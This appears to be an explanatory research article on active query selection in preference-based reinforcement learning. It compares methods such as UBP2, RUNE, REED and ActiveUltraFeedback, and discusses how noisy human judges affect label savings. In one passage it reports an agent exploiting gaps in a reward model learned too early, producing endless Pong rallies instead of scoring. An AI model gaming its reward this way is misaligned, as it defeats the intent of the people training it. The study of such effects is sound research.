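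## How much does active selection save in experiments?

The theory doesn't settle how much an agent saves by choosing its trajectories and queries well, so this has to be measured in experiments. To measure the saving in labels, researchers have to run competing methods with several label budgets and find the smallest budget with which each still performs well. When the budget is fixed, as in UBP2's main tests, a method's lead mainly reflects a saving in steps.

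### UBP2 against three rivals

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with 1 million steps per run and 10 or 15 runs per task. A program that read the true reward answered between 500 and 10,000 queries, depending on the task.

One baseline was the same planner with all three uncertainty bonuses and the optimistic pair score switched off. This "plain planner" resembles MoP-RL, except that it learns its dynamics during the run. The other two baselines are model-free and build on PEBBLE. A PEBBLE agent first explores without labels to visit varied states. Later, it recomputes the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

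RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a bonus to PEBBLE. The policy learns to maximise

$$\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,\sigma_r(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of three reward models' predictions. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and decays on a fixed schedule. With the slowest decay that Liang and colleagues tried, it halves about every 69,000 steps. UBP2's weights have no such schedule.

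MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) is designed to learn more from the same labels, and it adds no exploration bonus. It trains the reward model in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a value function on the current reward, and the outer loop adjusts the reward according to how well that value function performs.

| Task | Labels | UBP2 | Plain planner | MRN | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.5 |
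| Close a window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Press a handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Press a coffee button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| Open a faucet | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 65.6 | 56.1 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 28.3 | 35.5 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
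| Hammer a nail | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

Each number is the percentage of successful attempts averaged over the whole run, so it depends on both how fast an agent learns and how well it performs at the end. If success on the drawer task jumped from 0 to 100% at a single moment, UBP2's 77.7% would mean the jump came at about 220,000 steps, and RUNE's 35.9% would mean it came at about 640,000. But an agent that succeeded in 36% of attempts throughout the run would score about the same as RUNE. Liang and colleagues report that RUNE with 5,000 labels opened the drawer in 99% of attempts by the end of training, so much of its deficit here may come from slower learning.

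UBP2 came first on nine tasks. Its lead was statistically significant on six tasks against the plain planner, seven against MRN and eight against RUNE. The plain planner's average was within two points of the model-free methods, so learning a dynamics model and planning with it did not raise average success much. Adding optimism raised average success by 13.5 points, and just over half of that gain came from two tasks, sweeping and opening the drawer.

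These experiments do not measure the gain over fully passive collection. RUNE explores uncertain behaviour, and its published settings also choose queries by disagreement. The plain planner is closer to passive, but it still follows the best plan it can find.

Tuning may also account for part of the lead, because Nabail and colleagues chose the planning horizons using the same tasks on which they report results. Lengthening the horizon from 7 to 11 steps on the coffee button and the two harder door tasks raised the average success rate across the ten tasks by nearly 3 points. The longer horizon lowered success on three easier tasks, from 97.8% to 96.3% on closing the door, from 93.1% to 91.6% on the window and from 93.4% to 86.1% on the handle. If the model-free methods were not similarly tuned for each task, UBP2's reported lead over them is somewhat inflated.

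### Do fewer steps also mean fewer labels?

The judge provides labels on a schedule, so an agent that reaches a given level of success in fewer steps has also used fewer labels. On the drawer task, UBP2 receives 25 labels every 2,500 steps, so an agent that learned the task at 220,000 steps would have used about 2,200 of its 5,000 labels. RUNE's published settings for the drawer task specify the same rate, with 100 labels every 10,000 steps. If Nabail and colleagues kept that schedule, UBP2 needed fewer labels as well as fewer steps to learn the task.

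UBP2 may still have needed labels after that point, because later labels correct the reward model as the arm's behaviour changes, and performance might decline without them. Nabail and colleagues cut the label budget on two tasks and report that UBP2 remained effective. This suggests that the original budgets were larger than necessary, but the test varied only UBP2's budget, so it doesn't show how many labels another method would need for the same result.

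The same number of labels may also require different amounts of work from the judge. UBP2 shows the judge pairs of ten-step segments, whereas RUNE's published settings use 50-step segments, so each RUNE query contains five times as much behaviour.

Liang and colleagues varied the budget for RUNE and for the method without the bonus. The table gives the success rate at the end of training, in percent, averaged over five runs:

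| Task | Full budget | No bonus, full budget | No bonus, half budget | Bonus, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66 | 64 | 80 |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94 | 86 | 99 |
| Press a button | 20,000 | 46 | 35 | 51 |

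On all seven tasks, the agent with the bonus did at least as well with half the labels as the agent without it did with all of them. The first six rows use PEBBLE as the base method, and the last uses PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Liang and colleagues also cut the labels by 80% on the window task. RUNE still performed well, but PEBBLE's success fell sharply.

PEBBLE chose queries by disagreement both with and without RUNE's exploration bonus, so the savings came from better trajectories rather than a better rule for choosing pairs. On the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true reward, which suggests that the extra exploration made the labels more useful.

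The size of the saving is less certain. One door-closing result, a success rate of 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, matches one failure in five runs, and several of the differences in the table equal the effect of a single run succeeding or failing. On the drawer, sweeping and unlocking tasks, halving the label budget barely reduced PEBBLE's performance, so a shortage of labels was not limiting it.

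Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) found no average benefit from RUNE's bonus in a later comparison, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They ran ten combinations of task and label budget ten times each, and scored returns so that 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward. RUNE and plain PEBBLE both averaged 0.46, while MRN averaged 0.57. RUNE raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 1.10 on a four-legged walking task with 500 labels, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.45 on a button-pressing task with 10,000 labels.

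### Which parts of UBP2 matter?

Nabail and colleagues switched off parts of UBP2 in an ablation with five runs per variant. The standard errors in the table below combine the per-task errors they report, assuming the tasks are independent. These combined errors are only a rough guide, because the reported errors are for the last evaluation, while the success rates are averaged over the whole run.

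| Switched off | Fall in average success (points) | Rough standard error | Tasks on which success fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Dynamics bonus | 6.3 | 4.3 | 8 of 10 |
| Value bonus | 1.8 | 4.6 | 5 of 10 |
| Reward bonus | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6 of 10 |
| All four | 13.5 | 3.6 | 10 of 10 |

Average success fell by nearly four times the standard error when every optimistic component was switched off, so optimism as a whole very probably helps. The effects of single components are harder to judge. Removing the pair score lowered average success by less than two standard errors, but success fell on every task, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall. The typical fall was about 4 points, and the average fall was larger because success on the sweeping task dropped from 36% to 11%.

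The average effect of the value bonus also comes entirely from that same task, sweeping. Removing the bonus cut success at sweeping from 36% to 4% but raised the average over the other nine tasks by nearly 2 points. Even the sweeping result is doubtful, because a variant with neither the value bonus nor the reward bonus succeeded 31% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the reward bonus is very harmful without the value bonus and nearly harmless with it. Chance differences between five runs are a simpler explanation.

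Other variants kept the pair score and used one or two bonuses:

| Bonuses in use | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward | 67.7 |
| Dynamics | 70.8 |
| Value | 72.5 |
| Reward and value | 69.8 |
| Reward and dynamics | 74.3 |
| Dynamics and value | 75.5 |
| All three | 76.1 |

Adding the dynamics bonus raised the average by 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on which other bonuses were in use. Adding the value bonus raised it by 1.8 to 4.7 points. The effect of adding the reward bonus ranged from −2.7 to +3.5 points and also varied by task. The reward bonus seemed to help with opening the drawer, where success was 9 points higher with it, but success at opening the door was 14 points lower with it.

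The arm can learn its dynamics without labels, so the reward bonus is the part of the planner that should make labels more informative. If the dynamics bonus contributes more than the reward bonus, the planner's optimism probably saves more steps than labels.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for PEBBLE, which learned faster with a bonus for reward disagreement than with one for dynamics disagreement. This may be because UBP2 plans with its dynamics model, so better predictions improve every later action. PEBBLE chooses actions without a dynamics model, and in that comparison it used the dynamics ensemble only to compute the bonus.

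Nabail and colleagues ran 9 of the 16 possible combinations. With the pair score off, they tested the agent only with all three bonuses or with none. They never tested the pair score alone, so its value to an agent that doesn't explore optimistically is unknown. They also don't say how pairs were chosen when the score was off. Random draws seem likely, but if pairs were chosen another way, the 6.8 points are not a gain over random selection.

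In one comparison of selection rules, selecting queries by entropy averaged 0.1% success at opening the door, compared with 69% when the pair score was turned off. A poor active rule may therefore be much worse than no active rule.

However, the summary statistic exaggerates that failure. Nabail and colleagues report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The entropy result has a standard error of 20 points, which is exactly what five runs give if one ends at 100% and four at 0%. The interquartile mean can also hide failures. Without the value bonus, success at closing the door was 96.4%, also with a standard error of 20 points, so one of the five runs may have failed completely.

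### Images and caution

In the ten main tasks, the agent receives exact numbers for positions and movements. Nabail and colleagues also tested two tasks, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, in which the agent sees a simulated robot only through images, which a pretrained network converts into numbers. On Walker Walk, UBP2 and the plain planner performed about equally well and beat the model-free methods. On Cheetah Run, the model-free methods beat UBP2, which beat the plain planner. Five runs on each of two tasks are weak evidence either way, but they show that UBP2's lead doesn't necessarily carry over from exact states to images.

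Making the planner avoid uncertain plans after training also lowered its success rate at pressing the coffee button from 86% to 51%.

### How hard is it to beat random pairs?

Researchers have tested pair selection without UBP2's planner since 2017, with mixed results. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. With 700 simulated labels on robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games, this method performed worse than random selection on some tasks.

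Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got a clearer result with PEBBLE on a walking four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL. Over ten runs, selecting pairs by disagreement or by entropy beat selecting them at random. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

In one test, the judge could declare a tie when two segments had similar rewards. Selecting queries by disagreement or entropy led to more ties than random selection, yet the agent still earned higher returns. A tie can be very informative. For example, if one reward model predicts a probability of 0.9 that the first segment wins and another predicts 0.1, a tie shows that both are wrong.

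*B-Pref* also replaced the perfect simulated judge with several imperfect ones:

- A *stochastic* judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it often errs when two segments are close.
- A *mistaken* judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference.
- A *myopic* judge gives more weight to the end of a segment.
- Other judges skip pairs in which neither segment shows the desired behaviour, or declare ties.

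PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did poorly when the judge was stochastic or made mistakes, but letting the judge skip pairs or declare ties sometimes helped. On the four-legged robot, agents trained with such judges did better than agents whose judge always had to pick a winner.

Active selection can collect more wrong answers than random selection, depending on how the judge errs. A mistaken judge errs equally often on random and carefully chosen pairs, but a stochastic judge errs most on close pairs. If two segments differ by 0.2 in summed reward, the stochastic judge picks the worse one 45% of the time. Entropy selection looks for pairs that the model predicts are close, so it runs into these errors more often. The UBP2 experiments use a perfect judge, so their results do not show this effect.

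Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained agents to balance the preferences of several judges. They draw pairs at random by default, but also tested entropy selection from ten times as many candidates on a running robot. Over five runs, entropy selection stayed slightly ahead, but random selection achieved most of the return without the extra computation. All candidates came from an initial period of exploration, during which the agent sought out varied states. The pool therefore contained none of the behaviour the agent learned later, which limits what a selection rule could find in it. The pool was also already varied, which helps random selection.

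Random selection was also competitive with information gain in PreferenceEKF and with disagreement in the OPRIDE ablation. But information gain helped an ordinary ensemble, and OPRIDE's rule clearly beat random selection. The benefit therefore depends on the combination of selection rule and model.

For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a two-stage active rule under equal label budgets. It argues that active selection helps less when the candidates come from the current policy and are varied and relevant, which applies to robots too. A planner like UBP2's is meant to produce such candidates, so good trajectories could reduce the need for a good rule for choosing pairs. Nabail and colleagues never tested the pair score alone, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

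### What else saves labels?

Changes unrelated to ranking pairs, such as using longer segments, can save as much as active selection or more. With 300 queries per judge, Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. The shorter ones led to faster progress at first but soon reached a plateau, while performance with 50-step segments kept improving. Segment length had a larger effect than entropy selection. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had similarly found that single frames required many more comparisons than short clips. But longer clips take longer to watch and were less helpful per frame, so needing fewer labels may not reduce the judge's work proportionally.

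The timing of queries also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned to exploit the gaps. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Spreading the same number of queries over training avoids this. The exact schedule seems less important, since Lee and colleagues found no large gain from making more queries early or late instead of at a steady rate.

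The largest reported saving in labels comes from a better reward network. An ordinary reward model learns only from labelled segments, and 50 labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps. REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), from Metcalf and colleagues, also learns from all the unlabelled steps. It trains the inner layers of the reward network to predict a compressed version of the next state, then adds a linear layer that converts their output into a reward. The labels therefore only have to train a reward on features that already reflect the effects of actions.

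Metcalf and colleagues report that 50 labels achieved with REED what existing methods needed 500 for. Their scores, averaged over training, come fairly close to this on three simulated robots:

| Robot | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
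| Running cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

REED's distillation version trains the predicted state to be close to the real one, and its contrastive version also trains it to differ from other states. REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 in only one case, the distillation version on the four-legged robot. On that robot, the contrastive version with 50 labels did worse than PEBBLE with 50.

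The saving was smaller on tasks like the drawer task. The distillation version failed completely on both Meta-World tasks. The contrastive version raised the sweeping score from 0.15 to 0.21 with 2,500 labels, but PEBBLE reached 0.28 with 10,000 labels. All these runs, with and without REED, chose queries by disagreement, so REED's savings were in addition to any from active selection.

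## Do the savings survive real human judges?

In most of the experiments so far, a program with access to the true reward picked the better segment every time. People find it harder to choose the more alike two segments are, and they make more mistakes when tired. They may have no preference between two segments or may disagree with one another, and a very short clip may not show them enough to judge.

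If people make mistakes equally often on all pairs, every method needs more labels, but the relative saving from active selection stays roughly the same. The saving shrinks if the agent's chosen pairs are harder to judge than random ones. Suppose people misjudge 10% of random pairs but 30% of the pairs the agent chooses. Each answer then gives at most 0.53 bits about which segment is really better for a random pair, and at most 0.12 bits for a chosen pair. To match random selection, the agent's questions would have to be more than four times as useful as random ones.

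### What a near-tie costs

To describe judges of different reliability, one can multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a factor $b$, which is higher for judges who make fewer mistakes:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one that gives higher rewards to gentle pulls and one that gives higher rewards to fast pulls. It can ask about two pulls of nearly the same speed, whose rewards differ by only 0.2 under each function, or about easing the drawer open versus yanking it, where the rewards differ by 3.

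| | Near-tie (difference 0.2) | Clear pair (difference 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Errors by a casual judge ($b=1$) | 45% | 5% |
| Information gain with the casual judge | 0.007 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Errors by a careful judge ($b=5$) | 27% | almost none |
| Information gain with the careful judge | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |

With the casual judge, one answer about the clear pair lets the agent identify the right reward function with 95% confidence. Reaching the same confidence from near-ties would take about 136 answers on average from the casual judge and about six from the careful one, assuming independent errors.

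Both pairs have the same entropy because the average prediction for each is 0.5. If the agent now assigns the gentle reward a 60% probability, the entropy with the casual judge falls to 0.98 bits for the clear pair but stays at 1.00 for the near-tie. Entropy selection would then choose the near-tie.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains that information gain avoids questions people find hard to answer because it subtracts the entropy of the human's response, which measures their own uncertainty when answering. In the paper's example, a robot doesn't know how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and the speed could be anything up to 10 metres per second. Volume removal tries to halve this range, so it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

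In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, people found information-gain questions easier than those chosen by volume removal, both in simulated tasks and with a real robot. The researchers also report faster learning. However, volume removal is an active rule known to choose near-ties too often, so this comparison doesn't show that information gain needs fewer questions than random selection.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 bits, the robot asks the careful judge about the near-tie but not the casual one. The designer has to decide how many bits a person's time is worth. Filtering also depends on the robot's predictions. If every reward model wrongly rates easing and yanking as equally good, the filter removes the question that would correct them.

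The robot also needs a realistic estimate of the judge's reliability. If it assumes $b=5$ but faces the casual judge, it expects 0.16 bits of information from a near-tie that can provide only 0.007, and then gives the answer too much weight.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks with preference labels from people and from a program. Most of the people were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with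 one another, and worked at an uneven pace, which led to too many labels for similar behaviour.

In two cases, people did better than the program. With a four-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, they favoured any progress towards passing another car. An agent trained on the game's own score learned little because it rarely passed a car by chance.

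Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. All the human runs selected pairs by disagreement, while the comparison with random pairs used synthetic labels. The experiment therefore shows how much human labels are worth, but not whether active selection still helps when people answer. Zhou and Biyik tested this more directly with crowd-sourced labels, and active selection improved none of the methods.

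A simulated judge can also consistently prefer the wrong behavior. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles et al., 2025) trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops using one person's answers. This person saw 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave 1,000 usable labels. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or 16 seconds per pair. The policy flew the loops in simulation and on a real drone.

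The same person had previously written a reward function for this manoeuvre. Excluding 76 ties, the person's choices agreed with that function on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that the written reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but an inconsistent judge or many near-ties could also have lowered the agreement rate. Showing the judge some pairs twice would help separate these explanations.

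The queries for the drone included random pairs and pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Merk and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of pair using the human judge's labels, so their result shows that 1,000 human labels can be enough for a difficult manoeuvre, but not how many labels active selection saved.

### Letting the judge express doubt

A simple remedy for near-ties is to let judges decline to pick a winner. Christiano and colleagues let people call two segments equally good, which the agent recorded as a tie, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the agent discarded the pair. The drone's judge could answer "I can't tell", and 64 of the 1,064 pairs produced no label. Pairs without a label still take up the judge's time, and a tired judge may answer "I can't tell" to avoid thinking.

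Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, ask for a choice and one of four confidence levels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". This allows eight possible replies, which can carry up to 3 bits instead of 1. Their method, uncertainty-unified preference learning (UUPL), represents the reward with a Gaussian process and assumes that

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\Big(\frac{R_A-R_B}{u_l}\Big)$$

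where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $u_l$ is the noise at confidence level $l$. Suppose $u_l$ is 0.5 for "very confident" and 2 for "very uncertain". If the model puts A ahead by 1 but the person chooses B, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.02 if the person is very confident and 0.31 if very uncertain. A confident answer therefore corrects the model much more than a hesitant one.

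People mean different things by "confident", so each participant first answers 50 calibration pairs about a known reward function. Knowing the reward makes it possible to estimate each judge's reliability, $b$. Ordinary answers from one judge cannot separate $b$ from the scale of the reward, because doubling $b$ and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Answers from several judges who share the same reward would show only how reliable they are relative to one another.

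Eight people tested UUPL in three studies against the Gaussian-process method of Bıyık and colleagues, which uses no confidence levels. In one study, a mobile robot had to fetch an apple without getting stuck among plants or knocking over a rack. After 20 pairs, participants rated the result 5.3 on average without confidence levels, 6.5 with uncalibrated levels and 7.5 with calibrated ones. When questioning could continue in batches of five pairs until the robot's uncertainty had dropped far enough, the rating for the calibrated version rose to 8.6.

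All three versions selected their queries actively, so these ratings mainly show the benefit of richer answers. Calibration takes as many answers as teaching two and a half tasks, so it is most useful when the same person will teach the robot several tasks. Each participant gave nearly 600 answers across the studies, enough for fatigue to affect the results. Peng and colleagues note that the method gains nothing from someone who always answers "very confident", and that it becomes less accurate if people change their minds or use the confidence levels inconsistently.

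Merk and colleagues model the judge's noise without extra input from the judge by replacing $u_l$ in the formula with the disagreement among the reward models. This treats the agent's uncertainty as if it were the judge's error rate. When the reward models agree, the formula implies that the judge almost never makes a mistake. A penalty during training keeps the disagreement from vanishing, but the penalty doesn't measure how often the judge errs.

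Confidence levels don't help when judges want different things. If half of them strongly prefer a fast pull and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one, a single reward model learns to predict a 0.5 probability for each, just as it would if every judge were indifferent. With few labels, ensemble members may also disagree about this pair. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* warns that standard ensemble methods confuse such conflict with a lack of data. An agent could therefore use its limited labels on questions that more answers won't settle. To learn what each judge wants, it has to record who gave each answer and collect enough answers from every judge, which raises the total number of labels.

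### Longer segments and clearer questions

UBP2's ten-step segments last one second on an arm that takes ten actions a second, but only 0.2 seconds on the drone, which takes 50 commands a second. A person might not recognise the movement in 0.2 seconds.

Longer segments can also turn a near-tie into a clear difference. Suppose easing the drawer open earns 0.05 more reward per step than yanking it. Over ten steps the difference is 0.5, and the casual judge picks the wrong segment 38% of the time. If the segments last 50 steps, the difference grows to 2.5 and the error rate falls to 8%. If the agent is choosing between this reward function and its exact opposite, the longer pair gives 14 times as much information but takes five times as long to watch.

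Christiano and colleagues found longer clips less helpful per frame. A likely reason is that a real clip puts good and bad steps under a single label. People also needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, but beyond a certain length, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers used the shortest clips in that range.

People may also overlook the difference the robot is asking about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that learns to carry coffee from demonstrations in which the person pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. The robot detects this, discards what it inferred about that distance and keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favors pairs that differ in distance from the bystander, and asks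 the person to focus on that distance.

In simulation, correcting the robot's initial beliefs improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The user study is evidence that choosing better questions helps with real people, although the robot must start with demonstrations and a list of possible features.

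The explanations add a risk because the robot assumes that the person follows them exactly. If an explanation concerns distance from a bystander but the person rejects a trajectory because the cup tilts, the robot still attributes the answer to distance.

### What would change for UBP2?

UBP2 used a program as the judge, and none of the human studies described here tested a planner with reward, dynamics and value ensembles. Christiano et al. and Merk et al. used only reward ensembles, and the other user studies used simpler reward models.

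A human judge would have to be available for a long time. If a physical arm took ten actions a second, UBP2's planner would control it for about 14 hours on the drawer task. The judge would receive a batch of 25 pairs roughly every four minutes and take one or two minutes to answer it. Larger, less frequent batches would be more convenient for the judge, but the planner would use an outdated reward model for longer.

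UBP2's pair score should at least avoid many near-ties. In the example with the casual judge, the clear pair scores 0.95 and the near-tie 0.55. Favoring pairs with predictable answers wastes some of a perfect judge's labels, but people would probably make fewer mistakes on such pairs.

UBP2's score favours pairs with the expected winner first, so a judge who habitually chooses the first clip would tend to confirm the ensemble's predictions. The judge in the drone experiment chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 pairs without a tie. The written reward was also higher for the first clip in 490 of these pairs, so the judge's choices may partly reflect real differences in quality. Showing the clips in random order would remove the problem with almost no extra work.

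Human mistakes could also affect where the arm goes. If inconsistent answers keep the reward models disagreeing about a certain kind of pull, the planner continues to add a bonus for it. The arm then makes more of the pulls that people find hard to rank, and these fill more of the later queries. Letting the judge declare a tie might break this cycle, since a tie moves all the reward models towards the same prediction.

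## What changes when the trajectories are texts from a language model?

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In the terms of the drawer task, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action and the finished response is a trajectory. The next state is the text so far with the new token appended. Because this rule is known exactly, the agent has no dynamics model to learn, and a bonus for uncertain dynamics would always be zero.

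The agent doesn't need a terminal value either, because it can write out the whole response and score that, whereas UBP2's planner stops after seven or eleven steps. Imagined and executed queries are also identical, since the judge reads exactly the text the model would have sent to a user. Only uncertainty about the reward remains, so a reward ensemble is enough for choosing pairs.

Both responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, not just the same constant to all rewards, leaves the fit to the labels unchanged. This is harmless as long as the model only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

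The correspondence no longer holds when something other than the model writes part of the text. An agent that runs a program doesn't know what output will come back, and in a long conversation the next state depends on the user's reply. The agent can sample a program's outputs without a learned model if it can rerun the program in a sandbox. But if it emails a customer, it would have to predict the reply, and uncertainty about that prediction would matter again. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules only on finished responses without tools, so its results don't show how such an agent should choose its queries.

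### Choosing two responses out of thirty

ActiveUltraFeedback is a procedure for collecting preference data. It handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. A frozen language model, whose weights never change, converts each response into a list of numbers. Twenty small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward.
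3. The mean $r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 20 rewards give every response a lower bound $r-\beta\sigma$ and an upper bound $r+\beta\sigma$, with $\beta$ set to 1 or 2.
4. A selection rule uses these bounds to pick two of the thirty responses.
5. The judge, a language model with 235 billion parameters, scores both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
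6. The heads train on the labels collected so far.

Freezing the large network makes the ensemble cheap to update. The loss for head $k$ adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L_k = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k^+-r_k^-)}} + c\,(r_k^+ + r_k^-)^2 + \zeta\,\|\phi_k-\tilde\phi_k\|^2$$

Here $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$ are the rewards for the preferred and the rejected response. The term with $c$ centres the rewards on zero, so constant offsets between heads don't count as disagreement. The last term holds the head's weights $\phi_k$ near their random starting values $\tilde\phi_k$, which keeps the heads different from one another, and this term weakens during the run. The frozen network was already a strong reward model, so the label counts exclude the preferences used to train it.

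To see how the selection rules differ, suppose a prompt has only four responses and $\beta$ is 1:

| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete and correct | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| B, nearly as good | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| C, fluent but possibly wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| D, off topic | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

- *Double Thompson Sampling* (DTS) draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest, then draws again until a different response comes out on top. It compares A with B.
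- *MaxMinLCB* takes the response with the best worst-case chance against its toughest rival, and then that rival. It also compares A with B.
- *InfoMax* takes the pair whose predicted preference is least certain. It compares B with C, because the bounds allow B a chance of winning anywhere from 62% to 96%.
- *Double Reversed Thompson Sampling* (DRTS) takes the highest response in one set of draws and the lowest in another. It compares A, or sometimes B, with D.
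- *DeltaUCB* takes the pair with the highest best-case probability that one response wins. It compares A with D, at 99%.

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB on the hypothesis that training depends more on the gap in quality between two responses than on how good either is. DeltaUCB closely resembles UBP2's pair score, and both can rank a pair first even when the ensemble predicts the preference with near certainty.

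### Gains over random pairs

Melikidze and colleagues ran each rule on about 60,000 prompts, with one pair per prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each data set by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the language model's own probabilities as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training and $\alpha$ a constant. Training raises this reward for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. IPO and SimPO are two variants with different losses. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over four benchmarks, which cover maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models,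 of a separate reward model trained on the same kind of data.

| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Gap in judge's score | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of all thirty | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 31.8 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
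| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 33.9 |

With DPO, the two gap-seeking rules gained more than twice as much as random pairs, while the other three active rules did worse than random. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as their designers intended, but paired two that were almost equally good. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, erratic models, because the ensemble already predicted with little uncertainty that the large ones would do well.

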